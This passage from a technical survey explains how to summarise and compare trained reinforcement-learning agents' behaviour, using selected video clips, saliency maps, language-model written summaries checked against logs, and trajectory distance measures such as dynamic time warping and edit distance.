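Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three Pac-Man agents, which they trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden, then chose the agent they would want to play for them. They earned a bonus for picking the better agent.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and the first clips from the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people chose correctly 50% of the time with the other method, these ratios would mean that they chose correctly 92% and 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, respectively. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the medium-difficulty comparison,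 between the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes.

The first clips misled participants most when they compared the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest choice. Participants often described the strongest agent as risky. Amir and Amir suggest that it took more risks early in the game, before viewers could see the benefits. The first clips also never showed one of its main skills, which was to escape the ghosts, eat a power pellet and then eat the ghosts. Watching from the beginning until time runs out is therefore a poor way to sample behaviour, even though it involves no deliberate selection.

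A second experiment with 48 people compared HIGHLIGHTS, the diversity variant and random clips. The diversity variant multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 4.2 on the hardest comparison, between the two weaker agents, but made no significant difference on the other two. In this experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three comparisons, with an overall odds ratio of 3.06.

People's confidence did not reliably rise with their accuracy. In the first experiment's medium comparison, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. In the second experiment, confidence again did not differ between the two methods, although accuracy clearly did. Amir and Amir think that people may judge a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it left out. A viewer's sense of understanding an agent is therefore a poor guide to whether they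 need more clips.

Participants in these experiments judged which agent was better, which can already be seen from the average scores. They were not asked how an agent's episodes differ or why it fails. In the hardest comparison, many cited a single event to explain their choice, noting that one summary showed Pac-Man being caught. They chose correctly, but one capture in five selected clips is weak evidence of how often the agent gets caught. Amir and Amir suggest that clips of states where two agents act differently might work better for comparing them.

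### Choosing moments by other criteria

Sequeira and Gervasio use several criteria, which they call interestingness elements:

| Element | How the program finds it |
|---|---|
| Frequent and infrequent situations | states that the agent visited most or least often |
| Certain and uncertain choices | states where it nearly always took the same action, or spread its choices over many |
| Maxima and minima | states whose estimated value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state that followed them in the data |
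| Sequences | the most likely path from a minimum to a maximum, with some preference for high-value endings |

They measure uncertainty by how evenly the agent's choices are spread over N possible actions:

evenness = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) ÷ ln N

Here p(a) is the share of visits on which the agent took action a. With four actions, the evenness is 0 if the agent always takes the same one, 0.5 if it splits its choices equally between two, and 1 if it uses all four equally. The frequency and certainty elements don't require Q-values, so they also work for agents that learn only a policy.

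Choosing clips of the most frequent states would probably capture the circling in the invented example, because the failed episodes account for 750 of the 2,170 recorded steps and the agent keeps returning to the same few states. Ranking states by importance might leave the circling out.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the elements on three Frogger agents. The optimised agent played well and reached level 4.6 on average. The high-vision agent noticed cars from too far away, spent a long time on the road and reached level 2. The fear-water agent had received such a large penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river. The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of 11 types of summary, and most types combined four clips of about five seconds.

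One question was where on the board each agent needed more practice. The table shows how far the answers differed from where the agents lost lives, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible difference).

| Clips shown | Optimised | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima only | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Minima only | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Frequent only | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
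| Infrequent only | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Summaries misled people when they showed only the good agent's bad moments or only the weaker agents' good moments. Summaries that combined frequent and infrequent situations worked best overall, although people still misjudged the fear-water agent.

The comparison can miss failures like circling, because Sequeira and Gervasio's figures for where agents lost lives exclude those lost by running out of moves. The high-vision agent lost 3,027 of its 4,326 lives this way. The score of 0.04 therefore shows that people recognised where this agent got hit or drowned, but not whether they noticed its main problem, wasting time.

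They also calculated the elements from 2,000 training and 2,000 test episodes together, but took clips only from the test episodes. Including training episodes can reveal situations that were hard to learn. Using only episodes of the final policy is safer for explaining a finished agent, because a state that was common in training may be rare under that policy.

### Adding saliency maps

Clips show what an agent does but not which parts of the image influenced it. A saliency map is meant to show this by highlighting the pixels that contributed most to the network's output. Huber and colleagues start from the Q-value of the chosen action and work back to the pixels, dividing the value at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. In the layers that process the image, they follow only the largest contributor at each step, which keeps the highlighted areas small.

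In one study, researchers trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal game score, another was rewarded only for eating power pellets, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 134 participants watched either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without saliency maps. For each of three pairs of agents, they chose the one they thought was better. They also picked out the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy.

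| Clips shown | Correct choices out of 3, without maps | Object score, without maps | Object score, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.63 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.55 |

The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved the object scores, with or without maps, while adding maps produced no significant improvement on any measure. The most encouraging result for maps was in people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies, where adding them to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.13, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.088).

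Some viewers also misread the maps. In pilot tests, people thought an agent was good when the highlighting covered many areas, because it seemed to be considering more information, when it had actually not yet learned what was important. In the main study, people mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy. Video may be part of the difficulty, since viewers have to follow the game and the highlighting at the same time.

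A more basic limit is that the method does not capture enough of the network's final layers, where the network separates one action from another. A map may therefore show that the area around Pac-Man mattered without showing why the agent turned left rather than right. The maps do depend on what the network learned, since they changed when Huber and colleagues replaced its learned weights with random ones, one layer after another.

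### Searching for starts that expose varied behaviour

All of these methods choose from episodes that the agent has already played, so they cannot show a behaviour that none of those episodes contains. Altmann and colleagues' method, REACT, instead searches for starting states that make the agent behave in varied ways. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes and recombines the best candidates found so far.

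It begins with ten random starting positions, each encoded as a string of bits. The agent plays from each one, and the program scores the resulting trajectory. New starts come from combining the strings of high-scoring ones or flipping single bits. The program keeps the ten best starts and repeats the process 40 times. The score of a trajectory τ is

F(τ) = D(τ) + min ‖(L(τ), C(τ)) − (L(t), C(t))‖

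D is the distance from τ to the nearest other trajectory in the set, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. L is the share of all positions the agent visits, and C is the average probability the policy gave to the actions the agent took. The minimum is over the other trajectories t. A run scores well if it goes somewhere new, or if its coverage and certainty differ from those of every other run. An agent that keeps circling the same few tiles has unusually low coverage, so the first such run would stand out, but a second similar one would add little.

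Altmann and colleagues compared the results with random starting positions. Their measure, fidelity, is based on how far each run's return is from the average for the set.

| Task and training steps | REACT | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Open grid, 35,000 | 0.744 | 0.355 |
| Grid with holes, 150,000 | 2.130 | 1.486 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 | 0.842 | 0.106 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 | 1.373 | 1.681 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 | 0.137 | 0.173 |

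REACT's runs had more varied returns than runs from random starts in the grids and, early in training, for the robot arm. In the open grid, random starts sometimes missed the positions from which the agent stood still. Once the arm had trained for longer, random starts gave slightly more varied returns, although REACT's runs still covered more of the space around the arm.

Fidelity is a questionable name for this measure because a set with equal numbers of successes and failures can score higher than one that reflects the agent's usual mix. Altmann and colleagues also relied on computed measures and did not test whether people understood the agent better. The method is most useful for discovering behaviour that is rare in ordinary episodes. The agent might never meet the chosen starting states in normal use, and in the grids it had trained from only one starting state.

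### Finding out how common a behaviour is

Selected clips, like failures found by a search, don't show how often anything happens, so Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely the agent is to encounter each situation.

Random clips can also mislead. They are usually drawn from all the steps in the recording, so more clips come from longer episodes. In the invented data, failures make up 15% of episodes but 35% of steps. About one clip in three would come from a failed episode, and a viewer could conclude that the agent fails more than twice as often as it does. Picking a random episode first, and then a random moment within it, corrects the proportion, though five clips are still far too few to estimate a failure rate.

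A better solution is to show a count beside each clip. The label on a clip of circling might read "15 of 100 episodes, all with a red door and a distant key", along with the episode's identifier and the rule that selected it. To get that count without watching all 100 episodes, researchers need a rule that a program can apply. For example, the program could flag any episode in which the agent spends 20 consecutive steps in the near room. The short successes last only 12 steps, so they can't trigger the rule, and in the long ones the agent spends part of the 28 steps elsewhere. The rule might also flag an agent that stands still, which most people wouldn't call circling. Watching a random sample of flagged and unflagged episodes would reveal such errors.

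## Summarising behaviour in words with a language model

A language model can search the logs of many episodes for patterns and describe them in ordinary sentences, whereas a program can count a behaviour such as circling only after someone has noticed it. The model can also describe patterns that never occurred, so its claims need checking against the logs.

### How SySLLM writes a summary

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, present a method called SySLLM. They tested it on seven agents in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, and two in the survival game Crafter. An earlier version of *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the full prompt and settings. For a MiniGrid agent, the method works as follows:

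1. The agent plays 50 episodes.
2. A captioner, which is a program that turns data into text, describes every observation and action. A typical caption might place a locked door in front of the agent and a key to its left, followed by "move forward".
3. The program stores each pair of captions with the episode number, the step number and the reward so far.
4. A prompt gives all of this to the language model gpt-4-turbo, along with a description of the task. It asks for recurring patterns, responses to obstacles, measures of efficiency and differences between episodes.
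5. The model writes ten summaries.
6. Another model turns each summary into an embedding. The program averages the ten embeddings and keeps the summary that is fifth closest to the average.

Admoni and colleagues chose a summary of medium closeness because the closest ones tended to be general and the more distant ones had more detail about particular situations. This choice does not test accuracy, because if all ten summaries contain the same error, the one that the program keeps will contain it too.

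Crafter episodes are much longer, so the model summarises each of five episodes separately and then summarises the summaries. This can lose patterns that span episodes. If an odd action happens once in every episode, the model may leave it out of each summary as too minor to mention.

### What the captioner leaves out

The model can only find patterns in details that the captions include. In the invented grid, if the captions mention a "locked door" without its colour, the model can't discover that all 15 failures had a red door. Captions that describe only the agent's view will also omit a key in the far room. At best, the model could find that no key appeared in the captions of the failed episodes.

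Captioning the full state would solve this problem, but the language model might then criticise the agent for ignoring a key the agent never observed. It is safer to include descriptions of both the full state and the agent's observations, and to label them.

The MiniGrid captions also give the locations of objects relative to the agent, so the model would have to work out from a long list of turns and moves that the invented agent is circling. Adding the agent's coordinates and the name of the room would make the pattern much easier to find, but whoever writes the captioner must already suspect that location matters.

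SySLLM's records also leave out action probabilities, although the language model is asked about the randomness of the agent's decisions. In a sample summary, the model could only suggest that variation in the agent's actions "might indicate a level of exploration or randomness".

### Patterns that the model invents

Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who had trained reinforcement learning agents to check the model's summaries. For each of eight agents, three of these experts watched a video of about two minutes and wrote their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into separate points and calculated recall, the share of the experts' points that appeared in the model's summary, and precision, the share of the model's points that the experts accepted. A partial match counted as half.

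Mean recall was 0.840 and mean precision was 0.839. The two Crafter agents raised both means, which were 0.814 and 0.819 for the six MiniGrid agents alone. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model invented very little. That is generous, because a precision of 0.839 could mean that the experts rejected about one point in six or found about one in three only partly right.

The experts also worked from two minutes of video instead of logs, so they could have accepted a false claim that happened to fit the video or rejected a real pattern that didn't appear in it. They sometimes noticed different things. For one agent, the model's summary covered 50% of one expert's points and 92% of another's.

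All three experts rejected the point "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." MiniGrid has no action for checking. Nearby walls appear automatically in the agent's observation, so it is unclear what event in a log would make this claim true or false.

The sample summary contains other doubtful claims. It describes an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door within 70 steps:

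- The model wrote that it had analysed 70 episodes. The researchers recorded 50, so it may have confused the number of episodes with the step limit.
- It found no evidence that the agent ever got stuck. In a larger test, agents of this type failed in 7% of episodes. At that rate, there is only about a 3% chance that 50 episodes would include no failures, yet the model did not mention any.
- It inferred that the agent had a "limited perception range" and suggested widening its view. This agent had a seven-by-seven view, while another agent in the study had only a three-by-three view. The prompt had asked the model to work out the field of vision and warned that the agent might not see the whole grid, which probably encouraged this answer.

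These errors came from gpt-4-turbo, and much stronger models are now available. A better model might count episodes correctly, but it still couldn't recover information that the captions leave out.

### Stating frequencies and giving reasons

In a separate study, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated a written summary from SySLLM and a video of clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. When asked which was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour, 75.5% preferred the written summary.

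The participants also received either text or highlight videos and had to match each summary to one of three 20-second videos of different agents. Both groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly on any of the three questions (p-values from 0.31 to 0.41). The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the differences didn't all favour the same format. For the agent with the three-by-three view, people who read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate. The study therefore shows that people liked the text, but not that it helped them recognise the agent better than the videos did. It also doesn't show that the formats are equally good, because an odds ratio of 0.58 would be a sizeable difference if it were real.

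Text has one clear advantage over a few clips because it can state a frequency, as in "The agent circled in 15 of 100 episodes." SySLLM's summaries often use vaguer words, such as "consistently" and "frequently". A program can count more reliably than a language model, so it makes sense to calculate the frequencies with a program first and include them in the prompt.

*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) takes this approach for a different purpose, to improve a policy. In early trials, giving the language model every raw trajectory led to incoherent changes. The final method instead supplies the trajectory with the median reward, the numbers of successes and failures, and the range of rewards and lengths over all the runs. For the invented agent, the median trajectory is a 12-step success, so the input would show that 15 episodes had failed but not that the agent had circled.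 Another version also supplies the best and worst trajectories, which would show the circling but not the long route, because the best and median episodes are both short successes.

Claims about why an agent takes an action are harder to support than claims about how often it does so. The language model receives captions, actions and rewards, but no information about the network that chose the actions. These data can show that an agent often turns right at walls, but any reason the language model gives for the turn is a guess, even when the pattern is real.

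Some participants took these guesses as explanations. One who had noticed the agent making seemingly random turns wrote, "The summary explains why." Another believed the text revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", including a rule to always turn right at a wall. Each agent in this part of the study was a trained neural network with no such rule written into it. The network may have learned something that works like one, or it may favour right turns only when nothing useful is in view. To find out which, researchers would need to test the agent in layouts where the two possibilities lead to different moves.

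A third participant praised the text for describing "information that isn't visible in the video". Such information can be a benefit of summarising 50 episodes, but the participant had no way to check it. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) therefore treats both faithfulness to the model's actual behaviour and the writing of usable summaries as research problems.

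### When the model watches a video

Captions are easy to produce in a simulator, where a program can read the positions of objects directly. Recordings of real robots may contain only video, so a model that can interpret images has to identify the events. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, used such a model to estimate a robot's progress on its task in each frame. They observed that models given a complete video often overlooked brief events and confused failed attempts with later successful ones, especially in long tasks, but they did not report how often this happened.

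The Agentic Reward System lets the model select a stretch of frames, view them at a higher rate and zoom in on part of the image. One copy of the model proposes a timeline of events, and another checks it against the video without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Every event must come with citations to frames that cover its whole duration.

In one 520-frame recording, a robot had to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. The first copy of the model estimated that the robot began gripping the stove knob at frame 95. The second copy rechecked this and changed it to frame 46. The researchers put it at frame 56 by eye, so the error fell from 39 frames to 10. The revised timeline also showed that the robot accidentally switched the stove off again, which is easy to miss.

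Hu and colleagues tested the system on 4,096 simulated robot trajectories averaging 390 frames. They kept the stretches of action where the model detected progress, trained a new policy to imitate them, and measured how often that policy succeeded.

| What the model did | Success of the new policy | Input per trajectory (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Received the full video only | 45.4% | 243,000 |
| Also inspected chosen moments | 52.3% | 413,000 |
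| Also checked its own timeline | 51.8% | 1,097,000 |
| Had a separate copy check the timeline | 57.9% | 981,000 |

Training on all the trajectories gave 44.2%, so the full video alone helped very little. Inspection helped more, and checking helped only when a separate copy did it. These figures measure the accuracy of the timelines indirectly, through the quality of the data selected with them. They are also probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same test to pick the best-performing version of each policy.

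At the same rate per trajectory, the full system would need about 98 million input tokens for 100 episodes. It is unnecessary for some recordings. On simple clips averaging 32 frames, a model that received only the full video did almost as well.

### Checking a summary against the logs

Admoni and colleagues pair several of the model's claims with performance figures that often don't test them. For example, they cite an agent's 93% success rate to support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door, but an agent that went to the farther object could succeed just as often. They also pair the claim that another agent "jumps" a gap in some lava with its 100% success rate, although MiniGrid has no jump action.

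A better check counts the claimed pattern itself:

1. Split the summary into single claims.
2. For each claim, write a rule that a program can apply to the logs. Do this before looking at any counts.
3. Count the episodes in which the pattern occurred and those in which it could have occurred.
4. List the identifiers of the matching episodes, then watch some of them and some that don't match.
5. Look for episodes that fit none of the claims.

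Suppose a language model wrote the following claims about the 100 invented episodes.

| Invented claim | Count | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent usually succeeds by the short route. | 60 of 100 episodes | Supported |
| It consistently goes to the room that holds the key. | 65 of 100 episodes | Too strong |
| It circles at red doors because the colour confuses it. | 15 of 20 red-door episodes, 0 of 80 blue-door episodes | Pattern supported, reason untested |
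| It checks for walls. | No countable event | Reword or remove |

Counting the episodes by situation shows that the claim usually fails when the key is in the far room. The total of 65 does not show this. The agent stayed in the near room in 60 of the 80 episodes with the key there, but it went to the far room in only five of the 20 episodes with the key there.

The twenty episodes in which the agent detours through the far room fit none of these claims. The invented summary does not mention this behaviour, and checking its claims one at a time would not have revealed the omission.

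*RevengeBench* (2026) includes another way to test whether a description is complete. One language model describes how a program behaves, and another writes code to imitate the program using only the descriptions. The same approach could work for a trained agent. The description "usually takes the short route" would not be enough to imitate the invented agent, because it doesn't specify when the agent does something else.

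Finally, researchers should repeat the counts on new episodes, since some of the patterns that the language model found may be coincidences.

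## Measuring how different two episodes are

Checking written claims against the logs works only for patterns that a person or a language model has already noticed. A program can look for others by calculating a distance between every pair of episodes and using these distances to map or cluster the episodes. The analyst has to choose which features describe each step and how to combine the differences into one number. These choices determine which episodes count as the same behaviour.

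A poorly chosen distance, like length and return, can't separate the invented detours through the far room from the necessary trips to fetch the key. Both kinds of episode go from the near room to the far room, back and on to the goal, so the distance between them may be 0 if the only feature is the room the agent is in. Adding a feature for whether the agent is carrying the key separates them, because the agent picks up the key in the far room only on the necessary trips.

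### Which features to compare

A distance computed on raw states counts everything the simulator tracks, including irrelevant details. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulated a robot arm whose trajectories had 21 steps of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers, but the simulated user cared about only four things, such as how close the arm came to a laptop. In a simpler grid version, two very different paths could have the same distance from the laptop and the same cup angle, while two nearly identical paths could differ in both. The distance also depends on units. A position that runs from 0 to 1,000 will outweigh a 0-or-1 flag for carrying the key unless the analyst rescales them, which requires deciding what is important.

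*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reduces each trajectory to 12 hand-made numerical features, including the frequency of errors and the share of steps that edit files. It compares these lists by cosine similarity, which depends on the proportions in a list but not on its overall size, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical. Such lists are short and readable, and they work for episodes of any length, but they can miss behaviour that their designer didn't think of, such as circling.

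Comparing actions alone misses what those actions led to. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) gives the example of a grid world where two policies choose almost the same actions, but a difference at a doorway keeps one of them from ever reaching the other side. One remedy is to count the consequences of a difference too. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) does this for language-model agents by adding discounted later disagreements to the present one.

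Embeddings from the policy network represent a situation as the network processes it, including the network's memory if it has one. They can omit anything the network discards. If the invented agent's network ignores the colour of the door, its embeddings won't distinguish red doors from blue ones. People usually can't interpret the individual numbers, and two separately trained networks will generally encode the same situation with different numbers.

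The choice of features can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) compared simulated robot hands with human demonstrations, on a scale where 0 means as close to the demonstrations as a random agent and 1 means as close as another human. On a hammering task, an agent trained to copy the demonstrations scored 0.47 when the comparison used actions and −0.16 when it used states. Its actions were fairly close to the human ones, but its states were further from them than a random agent's, and it never completed the task. A likely reason is that small errors in each action added up.

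### Step-by-step distance

The simplest distance compares the first step of one episode with the first step of the other, the second with the second, and so on. For sequences S and T with n steps each, the Euclidean distance is

d(S, T) = √[ (S₁ − T₁)² + (S₂ − T₂)² + … + (Sₙ − Tₙ)² ]

Measuring the distance between two episodes step by step requires them to have equal lengths. To compare a 12-step success with a 50-step failure in which the agent circles, an analyst could cut the failure to 12 steps, but this would discard most of the circling. The analyst could instead repeat the success's last state 38 times, but most of the distance would then come from the repeated states.

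Even when two episodes have the same length, a difference in timing affects the Euclidean distance between them. Suppose two agents walk down the same corridor, and their positions are (0, 1, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 2). The second agent waits for one step and then follows the same path. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the Euclidean distance is √2, or about 1.41. In a longer corridor, the same wait would keep the agents out of step for longer and produce a larger distance.

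### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets one step match several steps of the other sequence, as long as the matches stay in order. It fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the lowest total cost of matching the first i steps of S with the first j steps of T:

D(i, j) = |Sᵢ − Tⱼ| + min[ D(i−1, j−1), D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) ]

The table starts from D(0, 0) = 0, and all other cells in row 0 and column 0 are infinite. The DTW distance is the value in the last cell. For the two walks in the corridor, the table is:

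| | T₁ = 0 | T₂ = 0 | T₃ = 1 | T₄ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| S₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S₃ = 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| S₄ = 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The optimal path matches S₁ with both T₁ and T₂, S₂ with T₃, and both S₃ and S₄ with T₄. Every match pairs equal numbers, so the DTW distance is 0.

A drawback is that this distance ignores hesitation. If an agent stands still at the door for 30 steps, its path is at distance 0 from that of an agent that goes straight through. Extra laps of a circle add to the distance if the feature is position, because the program has to match each lap with part of the other path. If the feature is only the name of the room, an agent that circles inside one room before taking the short route to success is at distance 0 from one that takes the same route without circling.

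Herrmann and Webb (2021), in *Amercing*, describe two ways to limit this. A warping window forbids matches between steps more than w apart, but it doesn't penalise delays inside the window and can't compare episodes whose lengths differ by more than w. Their own method adds a fixed penalty ω each time the path moves along one sequence but not the other. The corridor example needs two such moves, so with ω = 0.5 the distance becomes 1. The 30-step pause at the door would add 15 to the distance.

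Herrmann and Webb set ω by testing which value best classifies labelled examples. Recorded episodes rarely have labels, so the analyst must decide how much a delay should count compared with being in the wrong place. With ω = 0.5, two steps of waiting add as much to the measured difference as being one tile off the path for one step.

*The Induced Matching Distance* (2025) points out that DTW also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. For A = (0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1, 1), the distance is 1 from A to B and 1 from B to C, but 3 from A to C. Software that relies on the rule to skip comparisons can therefore miss close matches.

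### Edit distance on actions

Numbers suit positions and speeds, but there is no natural way to subtract "pick up" from "turn left". Edit distance instead counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into another. Consider these two:

- forward, left, forward, pick up
- forward, forward, left, forward, pick up

One insertion makes the two sequences identical, so the edit distance is 1. In a position-by-position comparison, only the first action would match. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) divides the edit distance by the length of the longer sequence, which gives 0.2 here. Unlike plain DTW, edit distance counts every extra action, so hesitation increases the distance.

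Edit distance can also exaggerate differences. In the invented grid, three left turns leave the agent facing the same way as one right turn, yet the normalised distance between them is 1, the maximum. The result also depends on how much each substitution adds to the distance. *RevengeBench* treats any wrong direction in a snake game as a full error, but scores a poker raise by how far off its size is.

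Position-based distances can rate two left turns as very different because they happen on different streets. To avoid this, *Trajectory-to-Action Pipeline (TAP)* (2025) converts driving trajectories into action labels and uses them to search 25,889 trajectories for similar behaviour. The data had no labels showing which trajectories were alike, so the evidence that TAP works better than dynamic time warping (DTW) and point-by-point distance consists of examples.

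*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares episodes of language-model agents on four measures: the mix of actions, the whole sequence, the pairs of consecutive actions, and the first action. For example, "forward, forward, left" and "left, forward, forward" have the same mix of actions, so their distance on that measure is 0. Their normalised edit distance is 2/3, they share one of three distinct pairs, and their first actions differ.

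### Comparing the states visited

Another approach ignores the sequence and compares where the agent went. Kanervisto and colleagues use one such distance as a baseline. They divide the states into bins and calculate p(s), the share of steps spent in each bin s:

d = ½ × Σ |p₁(s) − p₂(s)|

The distance is 0 when two episodes divide their visits among the tiles in the same proportions, and 1 when they have no tiles in common. If one episode visits eight tiles once each, and another visits four of those tiles once each and the other four ten times each, the distance is about 0.41. Comparing only the sets of tiles would give a distance of 0, because it ignores repeated visits.

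Neither version records order. An agent that tries the locked door before fetching the key may visit the same tiles as one that fetches the key first. Including "carrying the key" in the state recovers some of the order, because the first agent reaches the door without the key.

Bins become impractical when the state has many dimensions. With ten bins per dimension, Kanervisto and colleagues ran out of memory on a walking robot whose state has 24 dimensions. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, give each state a short code of ones and zeros, based on which side of each of several random planes it lies on. They then calculate the share of one agent's codes that another agent also visited from the same start. All the planes pass through the origin, so states in the same direction from it get the same code however far apart they are. The result also depends on whose codes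 are the denominator. If one agent visits ten codes and the other visits those ten and 30 more, the overlap is 100% of the first agent's codes but 25% of the second's.

| Distance | What it ignores | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step Euclidean | nothing about timing | equal-length episodes in which timing matters |
| Plain DTW | pauses and differences in speed | finding the same route at different speeds |
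| DTW with a penalty | little, if the penalty is high | comparing routes when hesitation also matters |
| Edit distance on actions | what the actions achieved | comparing procedures made of distinct actions |
| Set of states visited | order and time spent | finding episodes that reached unusual places |
| Share of time in each state | order | finding circling or waiting |

The choice of distance sometimes makes little difference. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) compared the paths that optimisation algorithms take towards a solution. DTW, the mean pairwise distance and an edit distance for numbers ranked the similarities in much the same way, but cosine similarity, which compared the directions of movement, ranked a different algorithm closest to one called CG. *Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Similarity Measures* (2023) shows an example in which replacing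 DTW with an edit distance still gives four clusters, but with quite different members, so getting the same number of clusters does not show that two distances agree.

### DynamicsExplorer: a ball in a maze

In *DynamicsExplorer*, He, Lee and colleagues (2020) used trajectory distances to diagnose a robot controller. The robot tilts a circular maze to roll a ball from the outer ring to the centre. Its policy network reads camera images and keeps a memory of 256 numbers from frame to frame. The researchers trained it in simulation with one friction value, then recorded 120 episodes of up to 400 frames, one for each combination of 12 starting positions and ten friction values.

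The episodes had different starts and lengths, so the researchers could not compare them step by step. Instead, they measured the distance from each point on one ball's path to the nearest point on the other path, did the same in the other direction, and averaged the results. This measure ignores order, so the distance between a ball rolling inwards and one rolling back along the same path would be 0. That risk is small because the goal is always the centre of the maze.

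Clustering the paths revealed two kinds of failure. Some balls got stuck in an outer ring, mostly at higher friction, and others overshot a gate, mostly at lower friction. The balls that overshot had mainly started at the top right, which surprised the expert who had developed the controller. Training for 300 more steps from that position stopped the overshooting, while training from random positions took about 10,000 steps to do so.

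The clusters show only which episodes look alike. The evidence that friction matters comes from the test's design, in which the researchers set friction themselves and tried every value with every start. In the invented grid, by contrast, the door's colour and the key's position always change together.

DynamicsExplorer can also search for a short pattern inside longer episodes. Ordinary DTW must match the beginnings and ends of both sequences, but partial DTW lets the match begin and end anywhere in the longer one without adding to the distance. For the pattern (1, 2) and the sequence (5, 1, 2, 7), ordinary DTW gives a distance of 9, while partial DTW finds an exact match in the middle and gives 0. This helps when comparing friction values, because a ball may roll along the same stretch in fewer frames when friction is low. Warping also hides that difference in speed, so the tool lists the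 speed, friction and number of frames beside each match.

Users can search by ball position or by the network's memory. In one search, He and colleagues selected the memory pattern from just before an overshoot. The six closest matches all came from the controller before its extra training, and in all six the ball overshot near the same gate. They conclude that the pattern contributed to the overshooting. But the matches show only that the two occur together, since a ball approaching the gate too fast could cause both. Changing the memory directly would test this better, but they leave that to future work.

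Another search shows the risk of using embeddings. When the researchers searched with a single component of the memory, one match had the same actions, but the ball was in a different part of the maze. A search with two other components found eight stretches where both the actions and the ball's position matched.

### Testing whether a distance is any good

A useful distance should be smaller between episodes that people consider similar than between episodes they consider different. Bobu and colleagues note that people are better at relative judgements than at scoring similarity, so they show people three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. An analyst can test a distance by counting how often its closest pair is the pair people chose. Random guessing would match their choice one time in three.

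Bobu and colleagues asked ten people 100 questions each about a robot arm, and used the answers to train an embedding rather than to evaluate an existing distance. The embedding predicted the two features that mattered about twice as well as an untrained network's embedding did. Some participants struggled to weigh the two features against each other, even though the researchers had told them what the features were. Some also changed their judgements when they saw the scene from another angle. A distance therefore shouldn't have to match every answer, and it is worth checking first how often people agree.

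In the robot-hand comparison, the distance scores partly agreed with human judgement. Nineteen people judged which of two videos seemed more human. The three agents built from short stretches of human movement did best by both measures, and the same agent came last by both. But one agent ranked first on all four average distance scores, while the judges preferred another.

A distance measure should place two episodes close together if they differ only in ways that don't matter to the analysis. To test this, an analyst can copy some recorded episodes, change the colour of the walls, and measure the distance between each copy and its original. In the invented episodes, if changing the wall colour adds more distance than circling does, the clusters will reflect wall colour. Which differences matter depends on the purpose. Someone studying routes may want the measure to ignore pauses, while someone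 studying hesitation would want it to count them. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) applies a related check to whole agents. Two separate samples from the same agent were typically 0.060 to 0.069 apart, compared with 0.149 to 0.244 for different agents.

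## Drawing episodes on a two-dimensional map

The 100 invented episodes have 4,950 pairwise distances, too many to read one by one. A map makes them easier to take in by placing similar states or episodes close together. But reducing dozens or hundreds of features to two coordinates always distorts something, and some patterns on a map come from the mapping method.

### How episodes become lines

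To draw a map, a program starts with a list of numbers for each recorded step. The numbers may be features, such as the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key, or an embedding from the policy network. A projection reduces each list to two coordinates, so each step becomes a point. Joining an episode's points in order shows the episode as a line. Colours can mark the action, the estimated value or the time.

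In the invented grid, the lines for all the blue-door episodes would start together, and the lines for the 20 long episodes would split from the rest at the entrance to the passage. If door colour is one of the features, the red-door episodes may appear in another part of the map even if the agent behaves the same way.

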